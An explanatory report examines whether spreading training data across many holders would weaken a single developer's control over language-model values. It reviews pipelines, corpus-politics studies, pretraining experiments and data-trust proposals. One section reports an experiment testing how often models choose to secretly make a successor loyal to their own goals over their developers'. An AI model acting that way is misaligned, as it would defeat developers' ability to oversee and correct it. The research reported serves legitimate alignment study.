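# Would decentralising training data reduce a single company's control over AI model values?

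## What the claim says and how a language model gets its values

A large language model is a computer program that produces text after training on a very large body of writing. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build assistants on these models, and many of the questions people ask them call for a judgment, such as whether a country should take in more immigrants or whether economic growth should come before action on the climate. A model's answers often lean one way. That lean depends partly on the choices of the developer, the company or group that runs the training process and decides its settings, and partly on the training data, which come largely from other people.

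Decentralising training data means spreading the data, or the decisions about them, across many contributors, the people and organisations whose text, ratings or other material are used in training. Singh, Lu and colleagues, in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, want access to records that hospitals, laboratories and individuals will not hand to a large company. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists models that better reflect local contexts as a possible benefit. Some advocates also hope that if no single company holds the data, no single company can decide the model's outlook. Whether this is true depends on how the data are processed and used to train an assistant.

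### From collected text to a working assistant

A developer first collects text, mostly from the open web but also from books, encyclopaedias and computer code. A huge number of people wrote this material, but the developer picks the sources.

Next, software filters out duplicates, personal information, adult pages and low-quality writing. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, describe two kinds of quality filter: simple rules, such as counting "dirty words" on a page, and classifiers trained to recognise good text. The developer writes the rules or adopts those of whoever prepared a public dataset. The developer then sets the training mixture, which is the share of web pages, books, code and each language in the final training set.

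In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model predicts the next word of a passage, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to make the actual next word more likely. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) over more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet act as an assistant. The developer decides the model's size, its design and how long the training run lasts.

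Post-training turns the model into an assistant, usually in two steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on questions paired with the answers the developer wants. In LeCun and Manyika's published conversation *Learning Abstractions* (2026), the computer scientist Yann LeCun describes experts writing such answers and notes that the cost rises steeply as the range of questions grows. A developer can also take the answers from another model, which is called distillation. Either way, the developer chooses the questions and decides what counts as a good answer.

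The second step is preference optimisation. The model produces several answers to a question, people rate them, and further training makes answers like the better-rated ones more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the ratings to train a reward model, which learns to score answers as the raters would. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Some developers replace many of the human raters with a model that judges answers against a written list of principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution.

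Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, used ten questions to examine the public documents of six model series: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The developers all aim for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness in this step, but their documents often leave unclear who chose these goals. Chalkidis concludes that development teams choose them on their companies' behalf, with little or no reflection. The documents also give few details of how companies select and train raters or which ratings they discard. The audit covers only what companies chose to publish, so where details are missing, a company may have a careful procedure or none at all.

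The last step needs no training. Each conversation with the deployed model begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions about the model's role and limits. The developer writes one for its own assistant, and a business that builds a product on the model can usually write its own.

These interventions differ in the resources they require and in how deeply they change a model. Ball and Hackemann rate filtering pretraining data as the most demanding, since it takes very large computing resources and access to the whole pipeline, and as having the most fundamental effect. Post-training requires fewer resources, and its effects persist, though later training can undo them. Controls on the running model, such as system prompts, are easy to change and have only superficial effects. These ratings are judgments in a position paper, and Ball and Hackemann did not measure how much each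 intervention changes a model's answers.

Few organisations can make these choices for a leading model. Stanford HAI reports that industry produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, with OpenAI responsible for 19, Google for 12 and Alibaba for 11. The count is not comprehensive, since it relies on a list that the research group Epoch AI picks by hand, and it measures releases rather than use. Still, no firm on the list comes near a monopoly, so the "single company" in the claim is best understood as the developer of a given model. Outsiders can seldom check that developer's choices, because 80 of the 95 models were released without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the dataset sizes of several of their largest models. Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen, who mapped the alternatives for the Decentralization Research Center in October 2026, found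 working systems at most other layers of AI but concede that chip manufacturing and training at the largest scale remain concentrated among a few organisations.

### What a model's values are

"Values" here has a narrow, measurable meaning. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) starts from the stance of a single answer, which can be support, neutrality or opposition towards a topic. One of the paper's questions is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The topic is immigration, so an answer that begins "Yes, we should stop all immigration" counts as opposition. A factual question, such as one about the current immigration rate, would not qualify.

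A model's value on a topic is its average stance over many answers to many questions. In symbols, for a topic *T*,

*v*(*T*) = the average of *p*(*s* | *x*, *y*, *T*) over questions *x* and answers *y*, for *s* = support, neutral, oppose,

where *p* is the probability that answer *y* to question *x* expresses stance *s*. The result is three numbers that add up to one. Suppose, to invent a case, that a model gives only two answers on immigration. The first scores 0.8 for support, 0.1 for neutrality and 0.1 for opposition, and the second scores 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The model's value on immigration is then 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15.

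Bhatia and colleagues asked 50 questions on each of 11 topics and sampled five answers to each question, for 250 answers per topic. They took the questions from a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries. OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned the stance probabilities, and the researchers checked 100 of them by hand and found that they agreed with human judgment. Using one company's closed model for this is a little awkward, but the hand check offers some reassurance.

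An average score of 0.5 for support may come from a model that hedges in every answer or from one that is firmly in favour half the time. The measure also covers only what a model writes when asked, which may not reliably predict what it does elsewhere. In the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026), an effort to train a shared model across several countries, further pretraining on culturally grounded data changed how a model answered values surveys without significantly changing its behaviour in open-ended use. Bhatia and colleagues collect free-form answers, so their measure is closer to ordinary use than a survey is.

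### The argument for spreading the data

Reduced to its steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The data a model trains on shape its values.
2. For any given model, one company picks the data.
3. So spreading the data over many holders would spread the influence over the model's values.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) is a recent statement of the first step, tracing the skew in a model's values to the composition of its training data. Its example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, whose training data were over 93% English. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, LeCun has compared models to newspapers, which all have some bias. The English share of GPT-3's data shows that the input was lopsided, but not how much this affected the model's stances. Ball and Hackemann's survey comes closer to showing such an effect. They report that Western models censor themselves when users write in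 Simplified Chinese, and they attribute this to the Chinese government's influence on the text available in that language. If they are right about the cause, a party outside the developer changed a model's answers through data alone, without the developer intending it.

The fullest source for the second step is the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations with LeCun as its chief science advisor. In its launch statement for Project Tapestry, the Alliance says that the institutions that originate a model keep control of decisions about training data, objectives, architecture and evaluation, even when they publish the model's parameters for others to run and retrain. The CFA Institute (2026) reports that LeCun is worried about the "capture of information by a small number of companies".

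In the simplest version of the argument, from a proposal on the technology site HackerNoon, the choice of data determines a model's "personality", so a community should own the dataset. The AI Alliance has a more careful proposal, Tapestry, in which partners would train a common base model and keep their own data. However, Tapestry's operating principle includes "centralized technical integration", and a board of major contributors would govern the project. Each partner could also fine-tune the base model to its own values. Much of the protection against a single outlook therefore comes from having many derived models, which would help even if one party had supplied all the data for the base model.

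### The reply

The third step of the argument depends on conflating who supplies the data with who selects or uses them. The second step is about who picks the data, but the third is about who holds them. If a thousand archives hold the text and one company still decides which documents to keep, the second step is as true as before.

Peter and Devlin (2025) note in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that language models already train on the writing of a great many people. They argue that a company's control over what a model passes on must therefore lie in deciding which parts of that writing the model reproduces and which it suppresses. Post-training gives the company this power, since the company defines "helpful" and "harmful". For the same reason, they doubt that more inclusive datasets would shift much power. In the projects they reviewed, participants gave their views but had no authority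 over the final model. Peter and Devlin want to decentralise the setting of values in post-training instead.

A developer can also add to what contributors send. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a method in which a generator writes short reflections on passages of pretraining text, guided by a constitution that defines the values of the intended assistant. The model then meets a contributor's words together with a commentary the contributor never saw. (The constitution in question happens to list undue concentration of power among the things to resist.)

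Some advocates of decentralisation concede part of this. Singh and colleagues criticise federated learning, in which data stay with their holders and only model updates go to a coordinator, because the coordinator concentrates control in a few entities. In *What should open source AI aspire to be?*, a talk shared with Baack, Kasia Odrozek said that "every AI dataset is a governance system", because somebody decides what to include and what to filter. She also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on who sets ChatGPT's moral framework: "Ultimately, the person who can overrule these decisions is me."

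The reply is logically sound, but it does not show that the supply of data matters little. A filter can only keep text that somebody provided. Ball and Hackemann note that a model cannot produce information missing from its pretraining unless post-training or the conversation supplies it. Both sides accept that data matter but disagree about how much control the developer still has over the model's values once the data are fixed.

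### Four things "decentralising data" can mean

Proposals under this name change different parts of the process, and a scheme can change one and leave the others alone.

Decentralising training data can mean having many people supply it. Web text is already decentralised in this sense, though unevenly, with English making up a disproportionate share of GPT-3's data.

Decentralising can concern who *stores* the training data. In Tapestry's design, raw data never leave a partner's own machines, and only the model's parameters are transmitted. Storing the data may also give partners some control over selection, since the AI Alliance specifies that each partner decides which of its data are used in training. Everyone's updates are still merged at the core.

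Decentralisation can concern who *selects* the training data. The HackerNoon proposal would have members of an online collective vote on what enters the dataset, and a group that lost a vote could copy the dataset and carry on separately. This meaning comes closest to supporting the claim, because the company would no longer choose the data. The proposal is only a concept, and no model has been trained under it.

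Finally, it can concern who supplies the *judgments* used in post-training: the example answers, the ratings and the principles. A company can recruit raters in fifty countries but still write their instructions and decide which ratings to keep.

Popular versions of the idea tend to mix these. In *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, Daly (2026) suggests that a university could stay in charge of its own records, with its academics and outside researchers helping to assess its AI tools. Keeping control of the records is a matter of storage. The evaluation adds outside judgment, but of a finished tool, so it would affect the model's values only if the developer acted on the findings.

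### Two ranges: a test of control

Control is a matter of degree, so this report proposes its own test to measure it. The test defines two ranges for a single value, such as a model's average support for some policy. The *developer's range* is how far the developer's choices can move the value while the contributed data stay fixed. The *contributors' range* is how far contributors' choices can move it while the developer's choices stay fixed.

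In an example with invented numbers, the developer can move support for the policy anywhere from 30% to 70% by changing its filters, fine-tuning examples and system prompt, even though the contributed data stays the same. If those settings stay fixed, contributors can move support between 45% and 55% by changing what they send, a range of 10 points compared with the developer's 40.

Now suppose the contributors organise and their range doubles to 20 points, so that they can move support anywhere between 40% and 60%. Even with the new data, the developer may still be able to move it to 30% or 70%, in which case the contributors have gained influence and the developer has lost none. The two ranges would trade off point for point if support were a weighted average of what each side wanted, with the weights adding up to one, but not at all if each side's effect simply added to the other's. Which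 of these holds is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between stages of training. Decentralisation reduces the developer's control only where the developer's own range narrows, perhaps because a contract forbids certain filters or because the effects of the contributed text prove hard to train away.

The contributors' range also depends on the developer's settings. If a filter drops every document they send, their range is zero. The test also leaves out how each side would react to the other, because it holds one side fixed while varying the other. A developer that sees support rise by 10 points after new data arrive can use part of its range to lower it again. Contributors of pretraining text act first, and they seldom get a chance to respond after the developer has written the system prompt.

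Measuring either range properly requires training the same model several times while varying one side's choices. Outsiders cannot do that with the closed models most people use. Bhatia and colleagues, for instance, ran their post-training experiments on open models of three to eight billion parameters, and they did not study the values the models had picked up in pretraining.

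## How far pretraining data shapes a model's values

The first step of the argument is that training data shape a model's values. Researchers have tested this on open models rather than on GPT, Claude or Gemini. The most direct evidence comes from the few models whose developers publish all the text used in pretraining.

### Political content in four open corpora

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured the political lean of four corpora used to train three open models, then questioned the models on the same political issues. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle produced two of the corpora, Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3, and used them for the earlier and later parts of pretraining its Olmo 3 model. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 2 on the third, RefinedWeb. The research group EleutherAI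 assembled the fourth, The Pile, and trained its Pythia models on it.

Dolma 3 alone takes up about four terabytes, so the researchers randomly sampled 500,000 documents from it and 200,000 from each of the others, leaving out the parts devoted to code and mathematics. They dropped non-English text and had two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, label each remaining document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They counted a document as political if either model labelled it left- or right-leaning, and used Gemma's label when the models disagreed about which way it leaned. They ran the same procedure on the two datasets that the Allen Institute used to post-train Olmo 3.

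| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 example answers | Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
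| Olmo 3 preference pairs | Preference optimisation | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Political writing is a small part of every dataset, averaging about 5.4% of pretraining documents. Left-leaning political documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all of them. The ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents are highest in the post-training data, which a developer assembles deliberately and in much smaller amounts.

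The classifier misses more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true left-to-right ratios may be higher than the table suggests. On 2,923 American news articles that people had already rated, it identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. On 145 political documents from Dolma itself, it identified 81% and 89%. The classifier may also label neutral documents as political, and the direction of that error is harder to guess. About two-fifths of the news articles in the test were neutral, compared with roughly 94% of the documents in the corpora, so even a low rate of false positives could account for a noticeable share of the documents counted as political.

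The researchers also checked which news sites the documents came from. In the three corpora that record web addresses, 80% to 86% of the documents from outlets with a known lean came from left-leaning ones. This is weaker support than it looks because the list of outlets has 74 on the left and 20 on the right, and the researchers applied it only to documents that the classifier had already marked as political.

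Nobody has established why web text leans this way. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) suggests Wikipedia, news media and academic papers as a possible cause, since journalists and academics in many Western countries lean left on average. But it also notes that these sources probably make up only a small fraction of a pretraining corpus compared with blogs and social media.

### The match between the data and the models

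To compare the data with the models, Ceron and colleagues needed a number for each on the same scale. They chose eight policy issues, including migration, the welfare state, environmental protection, and law and order. For the data, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini judge whether a document supported or opposed each policy, and computed

stance of the data = (*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*),

where *S* is the number of supporting documents and *O* the number of opposing ones. The RefinedWeb sample contained 839 documents in favour of expanded environmental protection and 217 against, which gives a stance of 622 / 1,056, or about 0.59. A corpus with only supporters would score 1 and one with only opponents −1.

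For the models, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting advice applications, websites that ask voters for their views and match them to parties. For example, agreeing that childcare should be free for all parents at least three days a week counts as support for the welfare state. The researchers put each statement to a model in 72 different ways and sampled 30 answers each time. The model's score for a policy is its average agreement, with the sign reversed for statements that run against the policy, and again falls between −1 and 1. A model whose answers always support the policy scores 1, and one whose answers are mixed scores near 0.

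Each model then has eight stances, and so does its training data. The correlation between the two sets averaged 0.88 across seven pairs of model and dataset, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The stances in both the data and the models were mostly for welfare, environmental protection, international cooperation and minority rights, and against free-market economics, budget cuts and limits on migration. Most datasets and most models had only a weak stance on law and order.

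The correlations behind the average vary between models. Five of the seven pairs come from Olmo 3 at different stages of training, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.96. The correlation was 0.88 for Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb, but only 0.66 for Pythia and The Pile. The Pythia result is not statistically significant, partly because many of the model's answers were unusable.

Eight issues are also too few to estimate the correlation precisely. For Falcon 2, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98, so the true correlation could be moderate or almost perfect. The issues are not independent of one another either. In the study's coding, the left supports four of the policies and opposes the other four. Any left-leaning model or corpus will therefore tend to score positive on the first four and negative on the rest. That alone produces a high correlation, even if the corpus had no particular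 influence on how strong the model's stance is on any single issue.

A stronger test would compare models trained on corpora with different stances and check that each model follows its own corpus. The four corpora are too similar for that, so Falcon 2's stances would probably correlate almost as well with The Pile, which it never trained on, as with RefinedWeb. The language model that labelled the documents might also share the leanings of the models under study, though its labels agreed fairly well with human labels on 200 documents.

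Ceron and colleagues say their result is an association and does not establish cause. Pretraining text almost certainly has some causal effect on a base model's stances, because the model starts from random numbers and learns from nothing else. But control depends on how far those stances would move if somebody changed part of the text, and the correlation does not show this.

### Different curators, similar stances

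The corpora are too similar for the causal test to work, but their similarity is also informative. Ceron and colleagues chose corpora with as little overlap as possible, built by three organisations on different continents and in different years. The stances in these corpora still correlate at 0.96 on average across the eight issues. The most similar pair is RefinedWeb and The Pile, at 0.997, and the least similar is The Pile and Dolmino 3, at 0.93.

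Three organisations chose their pretraining data independently, and their models ended up with much the same outlook. This counts against the argument that whoever chooses the data determines the model's outlook. If a fourth organisation or a large committee also started from the English-language web, there is little reason to expect a very different result. On this evidence, a company's choice of corpus does not explain most of a model's lean, so there may be little influence to decentralise at this stage.

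Some evidence from China also suggests that training data shapes a model's values. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) cites research in which Chinese models' answers mostly match the positions of the American centre-left, except on topics that the Chinese government censors. Chinese companies presumably don't want to promote those positions, so their models could have picked them up from web text or from training on the outputs of American models.

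There are three reasons not to conclude too much from this correlation. First, it doesn't measure how strongly each corpus leans. A corpus twice as one-sided as another on every issue would still correlate with it perfectly. The Pile and RefinedWeb differ from the two Allen Institute corpora in the strength of their political leaning on foreign policy and free-market economics, and the left-to-right ratio varies from 1.66 to 2.55.

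The second is that, as far as anyone knows, none of these curators set out to change the politics of the corpus. They wanted clean, useful text, so their results show how much corpora vary when people curate for quality, but not how much a developer could change one deliberately. A curator who dropped every document that opposed limits on migration would get a very different corpus from the same web.

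The third is that all the documents in the study are in English. Advocates of decentralisation often have other material in mind, such as national archives and records in languages that the web covers poorly. The study's four corpora provide no evidence on whether such material contains different stances, or whether there is enough of it to matter.

### "Freedom" and "love"

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found a consistent difference in values between base models from different companies, which should not exist if those values depended only on the companies' similar corpora. They studied reward models, which developers usually make by training an existing language model further on people's ratings. In principle, a reward model should reflect the raters' preferences, whatever model it started as.

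The researchers tested ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. Each model scored single words as answers to 54 prompts, half of them like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half about the worst thing. The researchers then grouped the words using a dictionary psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of value. "Agency" covers individual achievement and independence, with words such as freedom, success and ability, while "communion" covers relationships, with words such as love, family and friendship.

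A Llama-based reward model gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom" when scoring answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. A Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The pattern held across the ten models. Among the ten top-scoring words, the Gemma group averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama group averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The preference reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, as it should if it reflects a value and not just a tendency to score certain words highly.

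The effect size (Cohen's *d*) was between 0.40 and 0.43, which counts as medium. The two groups' averages differ by about 0.4 standard deviations, so their scores overlap considerably. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random score from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

Christian and colleagues then traced the difference back to the language models themselves. They found it in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma assign to the same words, both after post-training and in the purely pretrained versions. They also compared the two families with a neat piece of mathematics. Under the theory behind RLHF, any difference between two models can be written as the reward that would turn one into the other:

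*r*(*x*, *y*) = *c*(*x*) + *β* log( *q* / *p* ),

where *p* is the probability that Gemma gives answer *y* to question *x*, *q* is the probability that Llama gives it, *c* depends only on the question and *β* sets the scale. Words that Llama favours get a high reward and words that Gemma favours a low one.

The raw ratio misbehaves for junk words that neither model would ever produce, since dividing one tiny number by another can give a huge one. The researchers therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

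score = ½ (*p* + *q*) (log *q* − log *p*).

If Gemma gives a word a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.4, the score is 0.25 × log 4, or about 0.35. "Freedom" scored highest of the more than 85,000 words and word fragments that the two models share, and only a formatting mark scored lower than "Love". The researchers repeated the comparison for 21 pairs, each made up of a Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion parameters) and a Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion). "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21, and the gap generally grew with model size.

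### How much preference data it takes to close the gap

Christian and colleagues tested whether raters can correct such a difference by training their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. In the run with about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing without ever closing.

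They then varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. The source of the pairs mattered little, but using more of them helped, and it took roughly 100,000 or more to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen showed an even stronger preference for communion than Gemma's, and had not converged with either of the others after 100,000 pairs. Another team's reward models showed a striking gap between Llama and Gemma even after more than 630,000 pairs, although that team had used a method designed to preserve part of the original model.

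This finding should caution anyone who hopes to spread influence through ratings, because the company that trained the base model has already shaped the effect those ratings will have. But the study traces the source to the base model, not specifically to its pretraining data. Llama and Gemma also differ in design and training method, and neither Meta nor Google publishes its corpus. The models in the controlled runs had already been through post-training at Meta, Google or Alibaba, so those runs alone cannot separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. The check on purely pretrained versions helps, but it covers only one small model from each of two families. One-word answers are also limited evidence of a model's stance on immigration.

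The result is compatible with the similarity of the open corpora, because that similarity was measured only on eight policy issues. Two corpora can both lean left on welfare but differ in how often their texts praise freedom or love.

### Experiments that change the corpus

Establishing that pretraining data affects a model's values requires training the same model on different text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. The study tested whether models learn how an AI behaves from what people write about AI, much of which describes machines that deceive or rebel.

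All four models trained on about 550 billion tokens, mostly web text. The first used the ordinary mixture. For the second, the researchers filtered out most writing about AI, which removed about 9% of the pretraining documents. The other two used the ordinary mixture plus about 1% synthetic documents, written by other language models in the style of news reports, research papers and stories. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems that behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AI systems that behaved well.

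Each test question described a scenario with two possible actions. In one, the model must design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The researchers counted how often each model chose the misaligned action, meaning the one that served the AI against its developers. They wrote synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the questions and held back another 1,503, based on textbooks, to see whether the effect would carry over.

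| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1% documents on badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| 1% documents on well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

This experiment is the clearest evidence that pretraining data shapes a model's values. The models were designed to differ only in their pretraining text, yet their rate of misaligned choices ranged from 9% to 51%. Documents about good behaviour cut the rate by 36 percentage points, while the same quantity about bad behaviour raised it by only 6, and not at all on the held-back questions. Some of the difference remained after all the models went through the same post-training.

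The researchers took the developer's role. They kept the collected web text fixed and changed only what they removed from it and added to it, so the developer's range on this measure is at least 42 points. They did not test the reverse, which would mean varying the contributors' text and keeping the developer's settings fixed. The added documents would presumably have had the same effect if a contributor had supplied them and the developer had kept them, but one per cent of this corpus is more than five billion tokens, and few contributors have close to that much text.

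Tice and colleagues also found that adding the synthetic documents only in the last tenth of pretraining changed the base model at least as much as spreading them throughout, while using a tenth of the quantity. Contributors who hand over their text do not control when it is used in training.

The experiment has clear limits. There were about 2,800 documents on average for each matched question, so the model had in effect been trained on the test. The held-back questions were new, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them as well as the matched ones. The researchers could afford only one training run per condition. Most importantly, they tested how an AI treats its developers, not its political stances. Those may respond less to pretraining data, because a newspaper column in favour of higher taxes, unlike a document stating that AI assistants accept being shut down, does not directly describe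 how the model should behave.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh, of the group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, tested something closer to an ordinary moral value. They took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had finished pretraining and trained it further on about 3,000 synthetic documents. The documents presented concern for animals as a normal part of competent work but contained no instructions to care about animals. On a 26-question test of moral reasoning about animals, the model scored 77%, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. However, the comparison favoured the document-trained model, which received about 5 million tokens of relevant text, while the other received about 0.2 million. The same Google model also wrote the documents and marked the test, so the marking may have favoured its own phrasing. The difference in scores was gone after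 fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, with up to 110 billion parameters, in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. To keep earlier pretraining from interfering, they invented a world of trading ships in which a dispatcher can either follow a charter of fair rules or seek the highest profit. They trained one copy of the largest model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on the same amount about dispatchers who seek profit. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same examples, in which the two motives led to the same choice. In later cases where the motives led to different choices, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second sought profit 92% of the time.

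So documents can settle a model's motive when later training leaves it open. They were less effective for instilling particular rules. When the fine-tuning examples left out two of the charter's seven rules, training on documents about those rules raised the largest model's compliance from 19% to 53%, but a 27-billion-parameter model's only from 26% to 37%. The effect was also fragile. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples were changed to favour profit, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it endorsed the charter in conversation as before. Asking the model about its values would therefore not have revealed the change.

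### What nobody has yet varied

None of these experiments changed the political content of a pretraining corpus and then measured the model's political stances, as a test of the argument about decentralisation would need to. Cost is a large part of the reason. Each of the four models in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the pretraining mixture in a small artificial language, and says that running the same experiment in natural language would be too expensive at the scale needed for reliable statistics.

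Models trained only on old text come closest to a complete change of corpus. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained from scratch on Polish text from before 1918, and lists a family called Ranke-4B whose cutoff dates run from 1913 to 1946. Putting the same policy questions to similar-sized models trained on old and modern text would give some idea of the largest effect a corpus can have. Contributors to a modern corpus would have much less effect than that, because most of the text around theirs would stay the same.

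In June 2025 Elon Musk announced a change on a comparable scale. He wrote on X that his company xAI would use its model Grok to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result. If xAI did this, the new model would be trained only on Grok's version of contributed text, and the number of people who had written the originals would hardly matter. The experiment with 1% of synthetic documents suggests that a rewrite could change a model's values considerably, at least before post-training.

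Musk's post only states a plan, however, and it is unclear how much of it xAI carried out. Grok's best-known change of character that year doesn't show whether rewriting the training data changes a model's values. Brazilek and Tidmarsh, citing *The Guardian*, write that content written by users shifted Grok into a persona that praised Hitler, and that account does not involve a rewritten corpus. To learn how a rewrite affects a model's values, xAI would have to train one model on the original text and another on Grok's version, give both the same post-training and compare their stances.

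## Ways of spreading training data across many holders

The experiments with changed corpora show that whoever controls the training text can change a model's values, at least before post-training. Proposals for sharing that control take four main forms. In a data trust, a legal body licenses text to developers on the public's behalf. In federated learning, holders train copies of a model on their own machines and a coordinator averages the copies. Holders can also train separate modules, which somebody later joins into one model. Finally, people can lend their computers to a training run over the internet. This last form is often called decentralised AI, even when one organisation has chosen all the data.

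| Arrangement | What the holder keeps | What the holder sends | Who combines the results | Who chooses the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data trust | A claim on how others use the text | The text, under licence | The developer | The trustees, then the developer |
| Federated learning | The text | A retrained copy of the model | The coordinator | Each holder, within the coordinator's rules |
| Separate modules | The text | One trained part of the model | Whoever assembles the model | Each owner for its own module, the assembler for the shared part |
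| Training over the internet | Its computers | Updates or intermediate calculations | Network software, under the organisers' rules | The organisers |

In all four, post-training falls to whoever ends up with the complete model, unless the parties agree otherwise.

### Data trusts and cooperatives

In a trust, a board of trustees manages an asset for other people, usually with a legal duty to act only in those people's interests. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national public trust for training data in a country with many AI developers, such as the United States or Britain. The trust would collect pretraining text by scraping the web, and add user data from companies such as Google and Meta, either with each user's agreement or by government order. It would also hold the ratings and example answers that crowdworkers produce. Commercial developers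 would pay a share of their revenue to license the data.

The proposed trust could give people bargaining power by negotiating for all of them at once. One person who threatens to withhold their writing has no leverage, because a few documents make no noticeable difference to a finished model.

The trust would also take over the first round of data selection. Its staff would remove errors and personal information, and would keep dangerous material apart from the main dataset. Chan and colleagues accept that these decisions depend on values, so they want a diverse panel of experts to make or supervise them and to publish the reasons. This would move the choice from a company to a board, but the people who wrote the text would still not make it. Control could even become more concentrated, because one board would filter the text for every licensed developer. Chan and colleagues warn that a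 government could force the trust to suppress politically inconvenient facts. They suggest giving the trust the independence of a central bank and funding it partly from royalties.

How much the trust would reduce a developer's control depends on the licence. Chan and colleagues mention royalties, audits of a model's outputs, limits on how the public can access a model, and procedures for removing a person's data. The most important condition for values is the requirement that the developer train only on the trust's data. This would rule out additions like the synthetic documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment. Read strictly, it would also stop a developer from writing its own fine-tuning examples. A licence could also restrict the stances a developer may train into a model, but Chan and colleagues don't propose this.

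A trust would also have to check that developers comply, and the proposal describes three methods.

- The trust hides secret pairs of prompts and answers in the data, then tests whether the finished model gives the answers. This would show that a developer used the data, but not that it used nothing else. Chan and colleagues are unsure whether any method of hiding the pairs would meet all their requirements.
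- The developer hands over copies of the model saved during training, with a record of the data it used between one copy and the next. The trust repeats some of the steps and checks that it gets the same parameters. This is expensive, and no version has a formal guarantee against cheating.
- The company that rents computers to the developer confirms that the deployed model has the same parameters as the one the trust checked. If the developer owns its computers and nobody else holds the parameters, Chan and colleagues concede that the trust can do little.

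A trust could use the records in the second method to notice if a developer dropped every document on one side of an issue, although the proposal does not forbid developers from doing so. None of the three methods covers the system prompt, so a developer can still give any instructions to a model with exactly the parameters that the trust approved.

Developers would also need a reason to sign. Chan and colleagues consider a ban on scraping infeasible because archivists and researchers scrape too. They suggest a law that requires the trust's authorisation for commercial training on scraped text, or a voluntary label like Fair Trade. The trust could also attract developers by licensing material whose copyright status makes it risky to scrape. In 2023 they knew of no effort to set up such a trust for training data. They saw a reason to do so soon, because human text loses some of its bargaining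 value as models get better at generating training data.

A data cooperative differs from a trust mainly in that the members who supply the data own the organisation and vote on its decisions. A July 2025 study published by the Decentralization Research Center and the Project Liberty Institute treats cooperatives as an alternative model of data ownership. Members would have a more direct say than the public has over a board of trustees. But as with a trust, their decisions can influence a model's values only as far as the licence affects training.

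### Federated learning

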